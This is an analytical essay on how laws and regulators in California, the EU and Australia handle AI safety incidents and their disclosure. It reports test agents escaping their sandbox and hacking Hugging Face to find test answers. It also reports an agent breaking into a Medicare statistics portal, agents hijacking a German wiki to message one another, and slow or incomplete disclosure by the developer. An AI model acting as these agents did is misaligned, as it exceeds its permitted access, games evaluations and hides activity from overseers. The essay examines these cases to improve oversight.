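Developers can reuse some of what they already publish. They usually release a new model with a "system card" that describes how they tested it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says a card with the required information counts as California's transparency report, which saves safety staff from writing a separate report. The EU requires similar information to go directly to regulators.

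Once a safety framework is binding, the meaning of any vague wording becomes a legal question. In February 2026 critics accused OpenAI of not following its own framework, and the company replied that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), though that unsigned website is a weak source. A company's lawyers may prefer a vague threshold because nobody can prove the company crossed it, but engineers need a precise one to know when to stop.

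### What developers ask of lawmakers

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but wanted a federal framework. In its announcement, Anthropic praised the law for leaving developers some flexibility and exempting smaller companies from unnecessary burdens. Because Anthropic already published a safety policy, complying probably required less of it than of competitors without one.

OpenAI lobbied against the California bill in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. OpenAI also suggested that state laws could become the blueprint for a national standard.

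Fortune (2026) pointed out that the request could help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it favoured safety after its own models had hacked another company. OpenAI was also planning more monitoring, and a legal requirement would make its competitors pay for monitoring too. The proposal still has merit because it addresses the kind of incident that SB 53 had just failed to cover.

State officials have their own interests. In December 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, joined 23 others in opposing a suggestion that the Federal Communications Commission could override state AI laws (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). A national rule could simplify companies' work, but it could also take power away from these officials.

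### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models, one of them unreleased, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On 16 July it published what it knew and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing days later and announced this on 21 July. KQED, which gives no dates, cites an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

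California's law probably didn't require a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm of a kind that didn't occur. The fourth is deception of the developer. It was unclear whether the agents had hidden what they were doing, and showing that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe would have been harder still. The law's exception for tests of deception doesn't cover a test of hacking skill, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of test.

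Arnold and Llerena object that SB 53 requires a report only if an incident involved deception, when officials may need the report to find out whether it did. Even a compulsory report would have needed little more than a date and a brief summary. OpenAI published a 37-page technical account on 26 August, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day. Voluntary disclosure therefore gave the public far more information than SB 53 would have.

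OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out a plan that consists mostly of improvement work, including tighter limits on network access, stronger isolation of tests, regular security testing, monitoring of the models' written reasoning and changes to training. The plan also centralises incident response, which should help the company both fix problems and report them.

OpenAI had earlier chances to make such changes. The agents' behaviour had emerged in its research environment in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. The public breach seems to have prompted changes that the internal signs had not.

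### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, during another internal test, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal held aggregated data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

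Official emails and text messages released in November show how slowly the news travelled. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. Four weeks later, on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later.

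Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports his explanation that staff chose the inbox because they saw the matter as a technical one to raise with other technical people. Security email addresses are also the preferred contact under OpenAI's policy on reporting flaws in other organisations' software. That works well when a researcher has only noticed a flaw, but here OpenAI's own agent had used it to get in.

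Australian officials then took several days to inform one another. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, took the portal offline and involved the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email.

Garrett McDonald, the head of information security at Services Australia, said his team had focused on verifying and limiting the problem. That was sensible for one portal, although the institute might have recognised sooner that other agencies should check their systems. A representative of the minister's office gave a different reason for telling the institute early the next week: "as we will get asked when they were advised". This reason concerns compliance, though the call might also have been useful.

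The officials also worried that OpenAI would disclose the breach before they were ready. By 18 September the company had said it would publish some incidents within six business days and others within 12. McDonald planned to ask it to agree not to publish anything about Medicare without mutual consent. The portal had already been offline for three days, so secrecy probably helped officials prepare more than it protected the data, though other government systems might have had similar flaws. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September.

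OpenAI changed its procedures afterwards. Kwon told the inquiry that it would now notify affected organisations even before it fully understood an incident. It had also begun monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper use of the internet. This had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company was also reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025.

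### Law, publicity or the company's own judgement

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | July | 18 June |
| OpenAI knew of its role | By 21 July | By 12 August |
| How the victim found out | Detected the intrusion itself | Email from OpenAI on 10 September |
| First public announcement | Hugging Face on 16 July, without naming OpenAI | Prime minister on 24 September |
| AI law requiring a report | Probably none in California; uncertain in the EU | None in Australia |

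OpenAI said it disclosed the Hugging Face breach early to help defenders understand what had happened and what models could now do. That may be true, but the victim had already published its account and gone to the police, so silence would have been risky. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that David Krueger, who founded a group opposed to the AI race, told people not to celebrate the company for being open.

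OpenAI took longer to disclose an incident when fewer people knew about it. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers, filled it with about 17,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that OpenAI's leaders knew weeks before they said anything. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company acknowledged on 5 September that it had not disclosed the episode, a day after outside researchers published their findings.

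The law may have mattered more in Europe. OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when. If the report arrived before the researchers published, a legal duty may have led OpenAI to tell officials before the public. If it arrived afterwards, publicity is the more likely cause. A Commission spokesperson said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about what the company would do next, which would link the reports to actual changes.

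OpenAI argued that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, in which AI systems act in ways that people did not intend. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* replied that the company had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which has reporting deadlines. But the episode fitted the Code's categories poorly, because nobody had stolen anything from the wiki or shown measurable harm. It is also uncertain whether the EU's duties cover an unreleased model. OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face breach mainly on its unreleased model, but CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* indicates that the other model involved was already public, so this uncertainty may not apply to the whole breach.

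The Medicare case is the best evidence that OpenAI acts on its own judgement. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. But OpenAI found the breach through a review it began after the Hugging Face breach became public. By then state officials were also demanding answers, so the effects of publicity, legal risk and conscience cannot be separated.

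Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review. Two days of that spending is at least as much as the largest penalty California can impose for one violation of SB 53, so fines under that law can't explain the review.

Publicity about one developer also affected others. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of records of its models' activity and told the Australian inquiry that it had found no similar cases on Australian government websites. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed other escapes from test environments within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

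### When one regulator's evidence reaches another

A company that looks hard for problems may produce evidence that is then used to punish it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that overlapping regulation makes this problem worse, because evidence gathered for one regulator can trigger duties under other regulators' rules.

Reed and colleagues give the example of a bank whose financial regulator makes it monitor its AI systems. If the monitoring finds bias, the bank may have broken financial rules, data protection law and the EU's AI Act at the same time. The bank's own records then prove that it knew about the bias, whereas without the monitoring each regulator would have had to argue that it should have known. Reed and colleagues conclude that when companies learn of a problem too late to prevent harm but early enough to establish responsibility,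 they "will naturally prefer ignorance".

A calculation with invented numbers shows when this would happen. Suppose one regulator fines a company $1 million for a problem the company finds and reports, and $10 million for a problem an outsider finds first, which has a 20% chance of happening if the company doesn't look. Not looking then costs $2 million on average and looking costs $1 million, so the company does better to look. Now add two regulators that punish only companies that knew about a problem, each with a fine of $1 million. Looking now costs $3 million and not looking still costs $2 million, so the company has a reason to stop looking.

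But another overseer could also make discovery more likely. If its inspections raise the chance from 20% to 40%, not looking has an expected cost of $4 million, and the company should start looking again. The example leaves out the benefit of fixing the problem, which also favours looking. As in the multitask model, the effect of an extra regulator depends largely on what it can observe and what it punishes.

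Reed and colleagues' argument is mostly about businesses that use AI, such as banks, and they don't measure whether any of these businesses has reduced its monitoring. Microsoft, which sells AI services to such businesses, funded the research. Some of their examples suggest that ignorance is a poor defence. A Dutch tax authority's scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate, but the data protection regulator rejected this. Britain's data protection regulator says it takes self-reporting into account when it decides on penalties, so a business that looks for problems and reports them may be penalised less.

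OpenAI's experience supports part of the argument. On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the company, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim is specific to AI. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" and that the suit also cites misleading statements to the public. OpenAI's own searches and disclosures probably contributed to that number, so a developer that had looked less carefully might have had a lower count. OpenAI complained that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had found.

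Yet Bonta also accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped before the attack, so failing to look can create liability too. British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI similarly alleges that the company failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a school shooting. Such claims are stronger against a company that had the information, but the liability would come from failing to act on it.

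OpenAI was still searching for incidents in October. This is only weak evidence against the idea that legal risk discourages companies from looking, because OpenAI was already under scrutiny and would have found it hard to defend refusing to look. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that 15 state attorneys general had told the company in early August to preserve everything related to the intrusion. Companies that haven't had a public incident are probably more tempted to avoid looking, and outsiders are least able to notice if they do.

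Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger within a single law. If a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, the company can do fewer of them or do them badly. They recommend minimum requirements and suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that nobody suffers for uncovering a problem.

### Inquiries and outside evaluators

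SB 53 didn't clearly cover the Hugging Face breach, but California attorney general Rob Bonta had other ways to act. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter report based on Politico, says his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". Bonta used his broader powers, whereas EPA didn't use a general duty that might have covered ammonium nitrate at West. His use of them is a good argument for keeping general laws alongside specialised ones.

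Other authorities are also asking questions. On 30 September a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The European Commission said it remained in close contact with OpenAI beyond the wiki report. Since August it has been able to fine developers for supplying incomplete information. Australia's task force is considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

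These inquiries depend heavily on records that OpenAI holds. Outside researchers can help by examining the evidence directly, as METR and Redwood did, but Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The behaviour behind the breach had begun in May, so their analysis could explain how the agents worked together during the attack much better than why the company had missed earlier warnings.

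Evaluators who work inside a company all year might see such warnings as they appear. The news agency ANI reported that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Embedded evaluators, like INPO's visitors at nuclear plants, could notice weak practices before anyone broke a rule. Without the right to choose what to examine and to tell an authority what they found, they would help the company find problems but might do little to inform anyone else.

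In September, the legislators behind the three state laws asked developers to go beyond individual promises and negotiate a joint safety pact that outside parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act, but they did not want the pact to replace laws.

### Scarce experts

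New regulators may lack staff who can understand the information they receive. Reed and colleagues think that probably only staff at major AI companies have the expertise to identify some system-wide risks, and suggest requiring those companies to do the analysis. In Australia, experts have called for more money and staff for the AI Safety Institute and the new Office of AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*.

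The best argument for having several overseers for now is that, if each has only a few specialists, one may recognise a danger that another misses. Closing all but one would also be risky before anyone knows which works best. But the benefit depends on their having different information. Hugging Face discovered its own breach, outside researchers exposed the wiki, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion. No regulator found any of the three. Sending one company's account to four agencies would add less protection than giving independent researchers better access.

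Agencies can also make better use of the reports they already receive. SB 53 (text on Counsel Stack) limits access to reports about internal use of models to staff with a specific need to know. This protects secrets, but Arnold and Llerena worry that such limits will keep warnings from officials who could act on them, and want states to share important information with federal agencies, which are better equipped to assess national security threats.

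The case against more overseers is that they may need the same few people at the developer. The team repairing a test environment may need the engineer who understands why an agent escaped, and so may the lawyers answering overseers in California, Brussels and Canberra. Cruise's Matthew Wood faced similar competing demands after the robotaxi crash. At AI developers, investigations seem more likely than routine filings to cause this problem, because a state incident report needs a few sentences, while a lawsuit can require months of searching records.

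The available figures don't show how much research time this takes. OpenAI's review uses around 7,000 specialised chips, so $500,000 a day comes to about $3 per chip per hour. That is a plausible price for computing alone, which suggests the figure includes little staff time. Kwon said the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". This suggests improvement work grew with outside scrutiny, but he was defending the company before an inquiry and gave no earlier figure.

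In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Spreading the work could put safety specialists closer to the people who build models, or it could leave nobody clearly responsible. The summary does not indicate that regulators' demands caused the change.

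To protect engineers' time during an incident, Arnold and Llerena propose that when a full report would interfere with repairs, the developer should send a simple notice immediately and the details after resolving the problem. OpenAI's email to Services Australia briefly described what the agent had done and offered a briefing. Sending a similar email on 12 August would have taken little time, and the agency could have closed the portal about four weeks earlier.
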